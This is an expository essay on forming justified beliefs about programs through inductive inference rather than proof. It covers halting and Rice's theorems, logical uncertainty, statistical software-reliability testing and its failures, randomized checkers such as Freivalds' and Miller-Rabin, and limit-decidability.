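# Forming justified beliefs about algorithms by inductive inference instead of proof

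## What it means to believe something about a program without a proof

A computer program is a finite text of instructions, and the text and the input together determine everything the program will do. But someone can have the text without knowing how the program will behave. Programmers, mathematicians and ordinary users hold many beliefs about programs that nobody has derived from the code, such as that a sorting routine sorts, that a search will not finish tonight, or that a chess engine will beat its owner. Whether such a belief is well founded must depend on the evidence for it, and some of these beliefs are well founded while others are not.

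In 2013, commenters on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, discussed how an AI system that rewrites its own code could trust the new version. The computer scientist Paul Christiano remarked that justified beliefs about the algorithms in question are enough, without proofs, and that he was content to reach them "in whatever way we can, including inductive inference". But he also held that nobody yet understood a formal framework that could capture reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", in which the reasoner holds a belief about their own algorithm.

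A program takes an input and either stops with an output or runs forever. A specification is a statement of what the outputs should be. For a sorting routine, the output should contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A formal proof derives a claim from stated axioms by fixed rules, and a machine can check each step. A formal proof that the sorting routine meets its specification covers every possible list. Inductive inference draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. For example, if the routine has sorted ten thousand lists correctly, it will probably sort the next one correctly too. Mathematical induction, despite its name, is a method of proof. It shows that a claim holds for 0 and that if the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next, and it gives the same certainty as any other proof.

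### What the halting theorem rules out

One reason not to insist on proof every time is the theorem that no program can solve the halting problem, which is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose a program H could take the text of any program p and any input x, and always output the right verdict, "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a second program, D, with H inside it. D takes the text of a program p and runs H on p with p's own text as the input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. If D stops when run on its own text, H must have output "runs forever". If D runs forever, H must have output "stops". H is wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

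Textbooks usually credit the theorem, a little loosely, to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. *The Halting Paradox* (2019) notes that Turing never used the term "halting", and reports finding no reference to a "halting problem" earlier than a 1958 book by Martin Davis, which names Turing's paper as the source of the formulation. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many of the usual attributions and examines their accuracy.

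In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about halting to nearly all other questions about program behaviour. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything, and not on how its code is written. "Returns the square of its input" is semantic, while "contains an if-statement" is not. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. Rice's theorem is that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial semantic property.

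The proof turns any such decider into a decider for halting. Suppose we had a perfect checker for squaring programs and wanted to know whether program a stops on input i. We could write a program t that takes a number n, runs a on i, ignores the result, and returns n². If a stops on i, t is a squaring program. If a runs forever, t never returns anything, so it is not a squaring program. Checking t would therefore tell us whether a stops on i, which is impossible in general by the halting theorem. The same argument works for another property if a program that has the property replaces the squaring step. (If programs that never output anything also have the property, the argument applies to its negation.) One consequence is that no tool can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program meets an arbitrary specification.

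Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but neither shows that the behavior of any particular program is unknowable. For one program and one input, a correct method always exists, because either a program that prints "stops" or one that prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, and the only difficulty is knowing which. Engineers also work around the general result by writing in restricted languages in which every program is guaranteed to terminate, requiring a proof with each program, or using checkers that reject some good programs so that they accept no bad ones. Both sides of the 2013 thread accepted this much.

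The halting theorem does limit what can be proved, though. Take any proof system whose theorems about programs are all true and whose proofs a machine can list one after another. If the system contained a proof for every program that runs forever that it does so, a machine could solve the halting problem. It would run a given program while going through the list, until either the program stopped or a proof that it runs forever turned up. No machine can solve the halting problem, so some program runs forever and the system contains no proof of it. This limit doesn't apply to programs that stop, because the complete record of such a program's run amounts to a proof that it stopped.

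So for any given set of axioms, some truths about programs can't be proved. This is probably not the usual reason for lacking a proof. Far more often, a proof exists but finding it would take more work than anyone is willing or able to do.

### Two ways to be unsure of an output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance, using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. She may also be unsure when she has all the relevant information but has not done the calculation, as when the computer works out whether the 87,653rd digit in the decimal expansion of pi is odd or even.

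Even odds are sensible for both the coin and the digit, but she has to look at the coin to learn how it fell, whereas she can work out the digit by thinking alone. Her doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty. Her doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the output of a fully specified computation, or about any other fact that follows from what one already knows. Practical cases involve both. Someone testing a sorting routine does not know which lists users will enter, and for most of those lists she also does not know what the routine would do, even with the code in front of her.

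An ordinary computer can quickly produce the 87,653rd digit of pi. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Qiaochu Yuan (2016) uses the 10^100th digit instead, which nobody has the resources to compute in a reasonable time. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is fixed, not random. Mathematicians have not even proved that pi is normal in base ten, meaning that every string of digits appears as often in the long run as every other string of the same length. Yuan's other example is the probability that some very large number N is prime. Before anyone tries any divisors, a reasonable estimate is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. This is a better estimate than 1 in 2, even though N is either prime or not.

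### Why ordinary probability theory forbids the second kind

Anyone who tries to put these guesses into the standard theory of probability runs into trouble at once. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic by a long calculation, and "if 1+1=2, then φ" is a theorem. It is a law of probability that if A implies B, then

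Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B),

because B holds in every case in which A does. So Pr(φ) must be at least as high as the probability that 1+1=2, which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and Pr(φ) must be 0. The laws leave no room for 1/10, which is the only answer a sensible person would give before doing the calculation.

Yuan calls an assignment of probabilities coherent if it meets three conditions: a trivially true statement gets probability 1; equivalent statements get equal probabilities; and Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B). Given the axioms, every provable statement is equivalent to a trivially true one, so the first two conditions give every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof is. A reasoner with coherent probabilities is therefore logically omniscient, which means it already believes every consequence of its beliefs.

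This has a strange consequence for beliefs about programs. If a program will stop after 10^100 steps, then it provably stops, so a coherent reasoner is already certain that it will stop and what it will output. Such a reasoner can doubt only those arithmetical statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. It may be unsure about some programs that run forever without a proof that they do, but never about a calculation just because it is long. People, in contrast, are mostly unsure about things that a long enough calculation or proof would settle. Nor could any computer supply coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic. A variant of D could compute the probability that its own output will be 1, then give whichever output that probability makes less likely. The probabilities would then be wrong about a provable fact.

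An account of why testing is useful has to begin with a reasoner who has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Some philosophers accept logical omniscience as a requirement on an ideal reasoner. But a logically omniscient reasoner who has the code and the input already knows the output, so it learns nothing from running the program. For that reasoner, testing known code on known inputs would be pointless, and so would every other way of learning about a program short of proof.

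In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good considered the claim that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. He thought it natural, at least for betting, to give the claim a probability of about 1/10, but admitted that he had to reject this judgment under his own theory, as under most others. He therefore weakened one axiom so that equivalent propositions must have the same probability only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. Under the weaker axiom, a set of beliefs with a hidden contradiction becomes unreasonable only when someone finds the contradiction.

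Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* considers a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Hacking applied the same point to the Dutch book argument, the main argument for the probability laws. That argument shows that a bettor whose odds break the laws will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. With the digit of pi, only a bookmaker who has already done the computation can see that the loss is certain. The argument therefore supports only a weaker rule, that logical relations constrain a person's odds once the person knows of them.

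These repairs permit a probability of 1/10 for the digit but give no reason to prefer it to 9/10. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to the whole family of proposals, since relaxing the law until someone has proved the implication leaves open which probabilities to assign in the meantime. Evidence has to guide that choice.

### When such a belief is justified

We call a belief about a program justified when the evidence makes it likely to be true, under assumptions that the believer can state. The assumptions matter as much as the evidence, as an example from Good shows. He observed that people doing applied mathematics often assume a convergent sequence is close to its limit merely because the last three terms are close together. Much numerical software stops for a similar reason. This is inductive inference about a computation, and it usually works. The belief is well justified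 if each step is at most half the size of the one before, because the remaining distance to the limit is then no larger than the last step.

Inferring that a sum has converged because its last few values are nearly equal can fail badly without an assumption about how fast the steps shrink. The sum of 1/n^1.01 for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on is about 13.5 after a million terms, and each new term adds less than a millionth. Anyone watching the running total would conclude that it had settled, but its limit is about 100.6. Three nearly equal values in a row can appear whether or not a sum is close to its limit, so the inference is good only if the steps shrink fast enough. Stating that assumption does not prove it, but it lets critics see what to attack.

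Many justified beliefs are probabilities, such as the 1/10 chance that a digit of pi has a particular value. They have to be tested over many cases, because a single digit cannot show whether 1/10 is right. One standard that Garrabrant and colleagues collect from earlier writers is calibration, which requires, for example, that about 30% of the claims a reasoner gives a probability of 30% turn out true. Another is that a reasoner should not be stuck at probability 0 or 1 on a claim that it can neither prove nor disprove. By that standard, inductive evidence can make a reasoner very confident of such a claim about a program, but should never make it certain.

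At least three kinds of evidence can justify a belief in this sense. A tester can run the program on a sample of inputs and count the failures. An observer can see that a single run has gone on for a long time without ending. And someone who reads the code can estimate from its structure how often a condition will hold. In all three cases, the believer is separate from the program. Christiano's qualification concerns the case where the program is the agent itself, or a successor it is about to build to act in its place. Löb's theorem is a special obstacle to proof in that case, because it limits what a system of axioms can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues took a different approach with their logical inductors, which are computable processes that assign changing probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about those probabilities.

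## Evidence from running a program on sampled inputs

Most beliefs about programs are based on running them. Under a few assumptions, probability theory determines how much a tester can conclude when no run in a sample fails, which is less than most people expect.

### What a clean record supports

Let p be the probability that the program fails on an input chosen at random from those it will meet in use. Engineers call the probability distribution of those inputs the program's operational profile. If a tester draws n inputs independently from this profile, and the program does not change in the meantime, the chance that all n runs succeed is

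(1 − p)^n.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, so a large p makes a long clean record unlikely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the failure rate at which the record had a 5% chance of occurring. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is one failure in 1,000 runs.

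A program that fails more often than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. To turn this into a probability that this program's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs a prior, which states how likely she thought each failure rate was before she ran any tests. The uniform prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes estimates based on it as common in safety work. Under this prior, the probability that the failure rate is below b after n clean runs is 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1), a formula that also appears in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*. For 3,000 clean runs and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability is 95%, so the two methods agree here.

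The uniform prior also yields a forecast. After n clean runs, the probability density of each rate p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of m further clean runs over these rates gives

∫ (1 − p)^m (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. After 3,000 clean runs, the next run will succeed with probability 3,001/3,002, but the chance that the next 3,000 will all succeed is only 3,001/6,001. The chance of 30,000 more clean runs is about 9%. So the record is good evidence about the next run, and poor evidence about any period of use much longer than the test.

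### Why testing cannot establish one failure in a billion hours

Some software has to be far more reliable than this. The most commonly quoted figure for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that level, a system has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The total risk is higher because each aircraft has many critical systems.

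If an observer with no relevant prior knowledge watches continuously running software for t₀ hours and sees no failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one-half when t equals t₀. To give even odds that the software will run another billion hours without failing, she must already have watched it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. She would need three times as long to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to one failure in a billion hours.

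In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a stricter requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in ten billion hours on average. If testers run one copy, the expected wait for the first failure is over a million years. Running ten copies in parallel reduces this to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 reduces it to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

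Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, examined possible ways to shorten testing. One is to supply test inputs faster than they arrive in use. If a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time is only 16 days. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so this method would save little time.

Another approach is to find and repair faults, then extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the later faults cause failures so rarely.

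A more promising idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes it more likely that another team's version will fail there too. The rate of joint failures therefore has to be measured by testing, which again takes too long.

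Computers have since become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation now makes very long tests feasible for some systems. The doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the procedure for judging outputs catches every failure. They also object to readers who attribute to them a fixed numerical limit on how much dependability anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

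### What prior evidence changes

These results assume that the tester knows nothing useful about the program beforehand. Usually she knows something, and it can matter more than the tests. The simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model treats prior knowledge as b hours of failure-free running already observed. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance that the program runs another t hours without failure is (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). For this chance to be 50% over a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, b must be 999,000, so nearly all of the tester's confidence has to come from what she knew before testing.

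A developer's track record is only partial evidence that a new system will be reliable enough. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of 20 projects, a uniform prior on its success rate gives a 21/22 chance that it will succeed in the 21st. That leaves almost a 5% chance that the new system falls short, even if the new project is just like the old ones.

Evidence that the program contains no faults at all would help much more. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose this as an explanation of how aircraft certification works. The reviews and analyses that regulators require do not measure a failure rate, but they can raise confidence that there is nothing to fail. If q is the probability that the software is free of faults, and f is its failure rate per flight if it is not, the chance of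 surviving n independent flights is

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n.

This never falls below q, however large n becomes. Flight tests then only need to provide some protection against the possibility that the software is faulty. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators can begin with enough confidence for a small fleet over six months, then use the record from that period to support a larger fleet over the next six.

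How strongly a clean record supports the claim that a program has no fault depends on how often the tester expects a faulty program to fail. Suppose she thinks the program is equally likely to have a fault or not. If she considers all failure rates between 0 and 1 equally likely for a faulty program, then 3,000 clean runs raise the probability of no fault from 50% to about 99.97%. If she thinks a faulty program would fail once in a million runs, the same 3,000 runs raise it only to 50.1%. Both priors fit the statement "there is a 50% chance that the program is free of faults", and the evidence for that statement may not favor either one.

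Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. The assessor states only the parts of the prior she has evidence for, then uses the prior that fits them and gives the least favourable answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how many more clean runs this can require. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and allowed any distribution within each range. In the worst case, reaching the same 99% chance required between 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs, depending on where they drew the boundaries between ranges.

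The difference is larger if one run fails. The uniform prior then requires about 9,200 runs in total, and the worst-case priors require between 52,000 and 63,000. If the stated evidence is too weak, no number of later successes can make up for the failure. Salako and Muhammad also discuss the common practice of repairing the fault and restarting the count from zero. Earlier work had shown that this is less cautious than keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair made no difference.

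### How the assumptions fail

All of these calculations rely on inputs from the operational profile, independent runs and an unchanged program. Each assumption has failed in practice.

In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. Its division algorithm used a lookup table, and five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel estimated that the chip would get about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers wrong. A tester who tried a billion random divisions would have had an 89% chance of seeing no error. She could then have correctly concluded that the failure rate for random numbers was below three in a billion.

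But people do not divide random numbers. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who found the Pentium's division flaw, had been adding up the reciprocals of large primes. Intel calculated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and how often, and got once every 24 days for the same chip. A failure rate therefore means little without the operational profile it assumes, meaning which inputs the users supply and how often.

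Volkswagen's diesel cars were a harder case, because the software's behaviour depended on whether the car was being tested. In official emissions tests, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory, with its wheels following a set pattern of speeds while the steering wheel stayed still. The software used signs like these to switch on the full emission controls, and it reduced them on the road. In 2015, American regulators reported that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. More laboratory tests would not have helped, since the cars passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Random sampling does not protect against such a program if the program can detect that the sampled runs are tests.

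Independence also fails when a control program receives inputs in sequence, because successive inputs are often alike. If an aircraft flies into turbulence or a driverless car into sudden rain, one failure may be followed by many more. For the same reason, 3,000 successive inputs from one smooth drive provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out how tests change an assessor's confidence when she has some doubt that they are independent. She begins 75% confident that the program fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and wants to be confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. Under the worst-case prior, tests without failures first raise her confidence and then lower it. This is because a program that fails once in 100,000 runs should fail about ten times in a million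 independent tests. If it has not failed at all, perhaps the tests were all alike and too easy, or the method of judging outputs misses failures. After enough tests without a failure, such explanations become more credible than the explanation that the program is reliable.

The decline does not occur if she has reason to think the program may be perfect, because a perfect program would also produce an endless clean record. But her confidence still has a limit. If she begins with a 70% probability that the program is perfect and a 10% probability that failures tend to follow failures, the limit is about 87.5% by Salako and Zhao's formula. To go higher, she needs another kind of evidence, such as an independent check of the test method.

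The American telephone network illustrates the last assumption. Its switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, and were one of the few examples Littlewood and Strigini could cite of complex software that reliable. On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network broke down for about nine hours, as much downtime as the requirement allowed in 180 years. Engineers traced the failure to a software update installed the month before. The earlier record was evidence about the updated program only to the extent that someone had reason to believe the update had done no harm. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code would need tests for each new version, and the testing would add up.

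The record may also leave out too much. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car carry out a planned manoeuvre. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one of their illustrations, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind, but a coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing the kinds. They found that an assessor using the coarser log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when she tries to use it cautiously. They also describe independence between successive decisions as "only approximate, at best".

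I would therefore treat 3/n as the best case for a tester who knows nothing else about the program. Relying on it is reasonable for an ordinary program with a stable population of users, but much less so when inputs come in correlated sequences or when someone gains from passing the test.

### Random tests with a guarantee for every input

Some tests also use random sampling but avoid most of these difficulties. The tester accepts whatever input she is given and makes the random choices herself. A theorem then bounds the chance of error for every possible input.

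The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the simplest one in the 1970s. Suppose a program claims that the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, is C. Recomputing the product by the school method takes a billion multiplications. A tester could instead recompute a sample of C's million entries, but if only one entry is wrong, a sample of 3,000 has just a 0.3% chance of including it.

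To test whether AB = C, Freivalds' check uses a column r of 1,000 entries, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. The tester computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. This takes about three million multiplications. If AB = C, the two results always agree. If not, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is this non-zero number times the j-th coin, plus a sum that depends only on the other coins. Whatever the other coins show, at most one of the two values of the j-th coin can make the total zero. So a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2, and it passes 20 independent rounds with probability below one in a million.

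This argument doesn't depend on where A, B and C came from or how many entries are wrong. Multiplying by r makes a single wrong entry affect the result for half of all the possible coin tosses. In ordinary testing, a fault can affect only one input in nine billion.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended the idea in 1990 to programs that compute a whole function. Let f take a string of bits and return one bit, and let addition mean adding bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Each round of the test picks x and y at random and checks this equation. As later authors sharpened it, the theorem is that if f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction d of inputs, each round detects a violation with probability at least d. If d is 1%, f has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 rounds, which is the 3/n rule again.

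So far, the test has shown only that f is probably close to some linear function g, and f may differ from g on the inputs users need. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld solved this with a second step. To find g(x) for a particular x, the user picks a random r and computes f(x + r) + f(r). Whatever x is, r and x + r are each uniformly random strings. If f differs from g on at most 1% of inputs, the answer is therefore wrong with probability at most 2%, and a majority vote over several choices of r reduces this further. The user's operational profile no longer matters, because the program receives only random inputs. Checking g in this way on the strings that contain a single 1 is enough to confirm that it is the intended function. The method requires f to be a fixed function, so it can fail if the program changes its answers after testing stops.

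The Miller-Rabin test, which Michael Rabin developed from work by Gary Miller, checks whether a large odd number N is prime. The tester writes N − 1 as d times a power of 2, with d odd, and picks a random base a between 1 and N − 1. She computes the remainder of a^d on division by N, then repeatedly squares it and takes the remainder again until she reaches a^(N−1). If N is prime, the last remainder must be 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and N − 1. So the sequence of remainders must either begin with 1 or contain N − 1 before it reaches 1. Any other sequence proves that N is not prime.

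For N = 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, N − 1 = 35 × 16. With base 2, the sequence of remainders is 263, 166, 67, 1, 1. 561 cannot be prime, because the square of 67 leaves remainder 1 and 67 is neither 1 nor 560. A simpler test that checked only the last remainder would not have shown that 561 is composite.

Rabin proved that for every odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases fail to show that it is composite. A composite number therefore passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/4^20, which is less than one in a trillion. The probability that a number that has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are. About 1 in 115 odd numbers near 10^100 is prime, so a randomly chosen one that passes 20 rounds is composite with probability at most about one in ten billion. Philosophers disagree about whether such a result counts as mathematical knowledge.

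In all three tests, the tester does not need to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, because a mathematical proof covers every input. She still has to trust her implementation of the test and her source of randomness. Randomness matters in practice because François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite number that passes the Miller-Rabin test for every prime base below 307, so a tester who always used those bases would accept it as prime. The larger limitation is that these methods need a problem with suitable mathematical structure. No comparable theorem is available for a web browser or a payroll system, so their testers have to rely on samples from the operational profile.

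## Evidence from a run that has not ended

A tester who samples runs needs each run to end so that she can judge the output. Sometimes her only evidence is a single run that is still going, and the question is whether it will ever halt. She will find out if it halts, but watching it can never prove that it will run forever, because a program that halts after a trillion steps may look the same until then.

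### Guesses that settle on the truth

An observer can eventually be right about whether any program halts by running it and guessing "it never halts" unless it stops, then switching permanently to "it halts". Her guess is right from the start if the program runs forever, and right from the moment it stops if it halts. This is consistent with the halting theorem, which rules out only methods that give a final, correct answer for every program. If the program runs forever, the observer never learns that her guess is final.

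Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each published a study in 1965 of methods that can revise their guesses. A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable in the limit if some computable method outputs, for every program, a series of guesses that changes only finitely often and settles on the correct answer. For example, an observer can decide in the limit whether a program halts on an odd number of the inputs 1 to 10 by running it on all ten in parallel, starting with the guess "no", and switching her guess each time a run halts, which happens at most ten times.

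Users want a sorting routine to halt on every input, but whether a program does so is not decidable in the limit. Suppose a method M always settled on the right answer. A programmer could then write a program E that contains M and a copy of E's own text. Case (2011), in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, compares programs that contain their own text to a robot that copies its own wiring diagram from a mirror. On input n, E applies M to E's own text, skips to M's nth guess, and reads on, halting only if it finds a "no".

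If M settles on "no", E finds a "no" for every n, so E halts on every input and M is wrong. If M settles on "yes" from the 500th guess onwards, E runs forever on input 500, and M is wrong again. So M cannot exist. The difficulty is that an observer never sees a program fail to halt on an input, and she never finishes checking that it halts on all of them. She could say "yes" whenever the program halts on the next input on her list, and "no" in between. She would then say "yes" infinitely often if and only if the program halts on every input, but her guesses might never settle.

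### Kelly's comparison with scientific induction

Kevin Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability: The Problem of Induction Internalized*, argues that uncomputable questions resemble the problem of induction, which is that no number of observed cases guarantees the next. Imagine a scientist who must say whether all ravens are black, and an opponent who chooses which ravens she sees. The opponent shows her black ravens until she says "yes", and then a white one. If she never says "yes", he shows her black ravens forever, and she never gives the right answer. The program D in the proof of the halting theorem plays the opponent's part against the decider inside it, so the problem is "internalized" in the sense that the opponent is part of the computation.

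A familiar response to the problem of induction requires only that inquiry converge to the truth, even if nothing signals that it has done so. Kelly recommends the same standard for uncomputable problems, and the halting problem is solvable by that standard. A reviewer of the journal version, *Uncomputability* (2004), wrote that the comparison "comes as no surprise to computability theorists", and Kelly credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold.

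The halting problem also arises within science if, like Case, we treat a scientific law as a program that computes the result of each experiment. Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be refutable by observation. But a program that runs forever on some experiment gives no prediction to refute, and no general method can distinguish it from a program that is just slow. This difficulty disappears if a scientist knows a time limit within which the right program finishes. She can then go through a list of candidates and keep the first that fits all the data so far within that limit. She will eventually reject every wrong candidate listed before the right one, and then stay with the right one.

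Kelly's analogy holds for what a method can guarantee, but a reasoner has more to go on with programs than with ravens. A program's text determines whether it halts, and someone may find a proof, whereas the colours of observed ravens do not logically determine the colours of the rest. To defeat a particular observer, an opponent would also have to design a program around her method, and there is usually no reason to suspect this of a short program written for another purpose.

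Convergence is also a weak standard, because it allows any behaviour for a finite time. A method that guesses "it halts" for the first 10^100 steps, and "it never halts" after that unless the program has halted, also settles on the right answer for every program. Counting changes of mind gives a reason to prefer the original method, since this one changes its guess twice if a program halts after more than 10^100 steps. But an observer cannot use the count to decide how confident to be after a billion steps.

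### How much a long run shows

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no relevant prior knowledge, the chance that a program will run for another t steps approaches zero as t grows. An observer who relies on the formula is therefore certain that any program she watches will eventually halt, however long it has already run.

To learn anything in favour of "it never halts", she has to give that claim some probability q at the start. Let S(t) be the probability that a program of this kind runs for more than t steps, given that it does halt. After t steps without halting, the probability that it never halts is

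q / (q + (1 − q)S(t)).

Suppose q is one half. If only one in a thousand of the halting programs lasts beyond a million steps, a run of a million steps without halting raises the probability that the program never halts to 99.9%. If half of them last that long, the probability rises only to 67%. So the strength of the evidence depends on how long comparable programs take to halt.

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Michael Stay consider all programs N bits long. There are finitely many, so those that halt have a longest running time, and any N-bit program that runs longer never halts. No algorithm can compute this critical time for every N, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Calude and Stay instead assume a computable probability distribution over running times. They prove that, for any k, one can then compute a time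 T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^−k of ever halting.

This theorem's result depends mostly on the assumption. Any probability distribution over running times gives very little weight to very late times, and if it is suitably computable, one can calculate when the remaining weight falls below 2^−k. For one distribution that Calude and Stay construct, the remaining probability falls below one in a million after about 20 steps plus a constant that depends on the machine. The wait is the same for a program of ten bits and a program of ten million. It comes from the choice of distribution, so it gives little reason for confidence about any actual program.

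The other argument concerns stopping times. If an N-bit program halts at step t, then "run this program and count the steps" is a description of t that is only slightly longer than N bits. Most numbers far above 2^(2N) have no description that short, so few of them can be stopping times. Counting leads to a similar conclusion, since 2^N programs have at most 2^N stopping times between them. But a program needs only one stopping time, so it can be unlikely to halt at a randomly picked later moment and still be certain to halt eventually.

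No computable waiting time can be safe for all programs. Suppose a computable rule gives a waiting time W(N) for programs of length N, and a computer reads the first part of each program as instructions and the rest as data. A programmer can write instructions that measure the program's total length, compute W(N), keep running until that time has passed, and then halt. If these instructions take up 100 bits, one in 2^100 programs of every greater length begins with them, so the share of programs that halt after the proposed wait never falls below that tiny fraction, however long the programs get.

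Calude and Stay acknowledge two practical limits. First, the waiting time depends on the machine, because a designer can make a one-bit program run any computation, or make each step take extremely long. Second, their threshold grows exponentially with the program's length. For example, a program of 3,484 bits can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The threshold for a program of that length is more than 10^2,000 steps.

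For some small classes of programs, there is a proved time after which any program still running will never halt. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* (2002), Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu examined all programs of up to 84 bits for one simple machine. They ran each for up to 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never halt.

### The fifth busy beaver value

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries. In 1962, Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting when started on a tape of zeros. (This S is unrelated to the probability S(t) above.) If such a machine is still running after S(n) steps, it never halts, so S(n) is the exact number of steps to wait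 before drawing that conclusion. No program can compute S(n) for every n, but by 1983 mathematicians had proved that the first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

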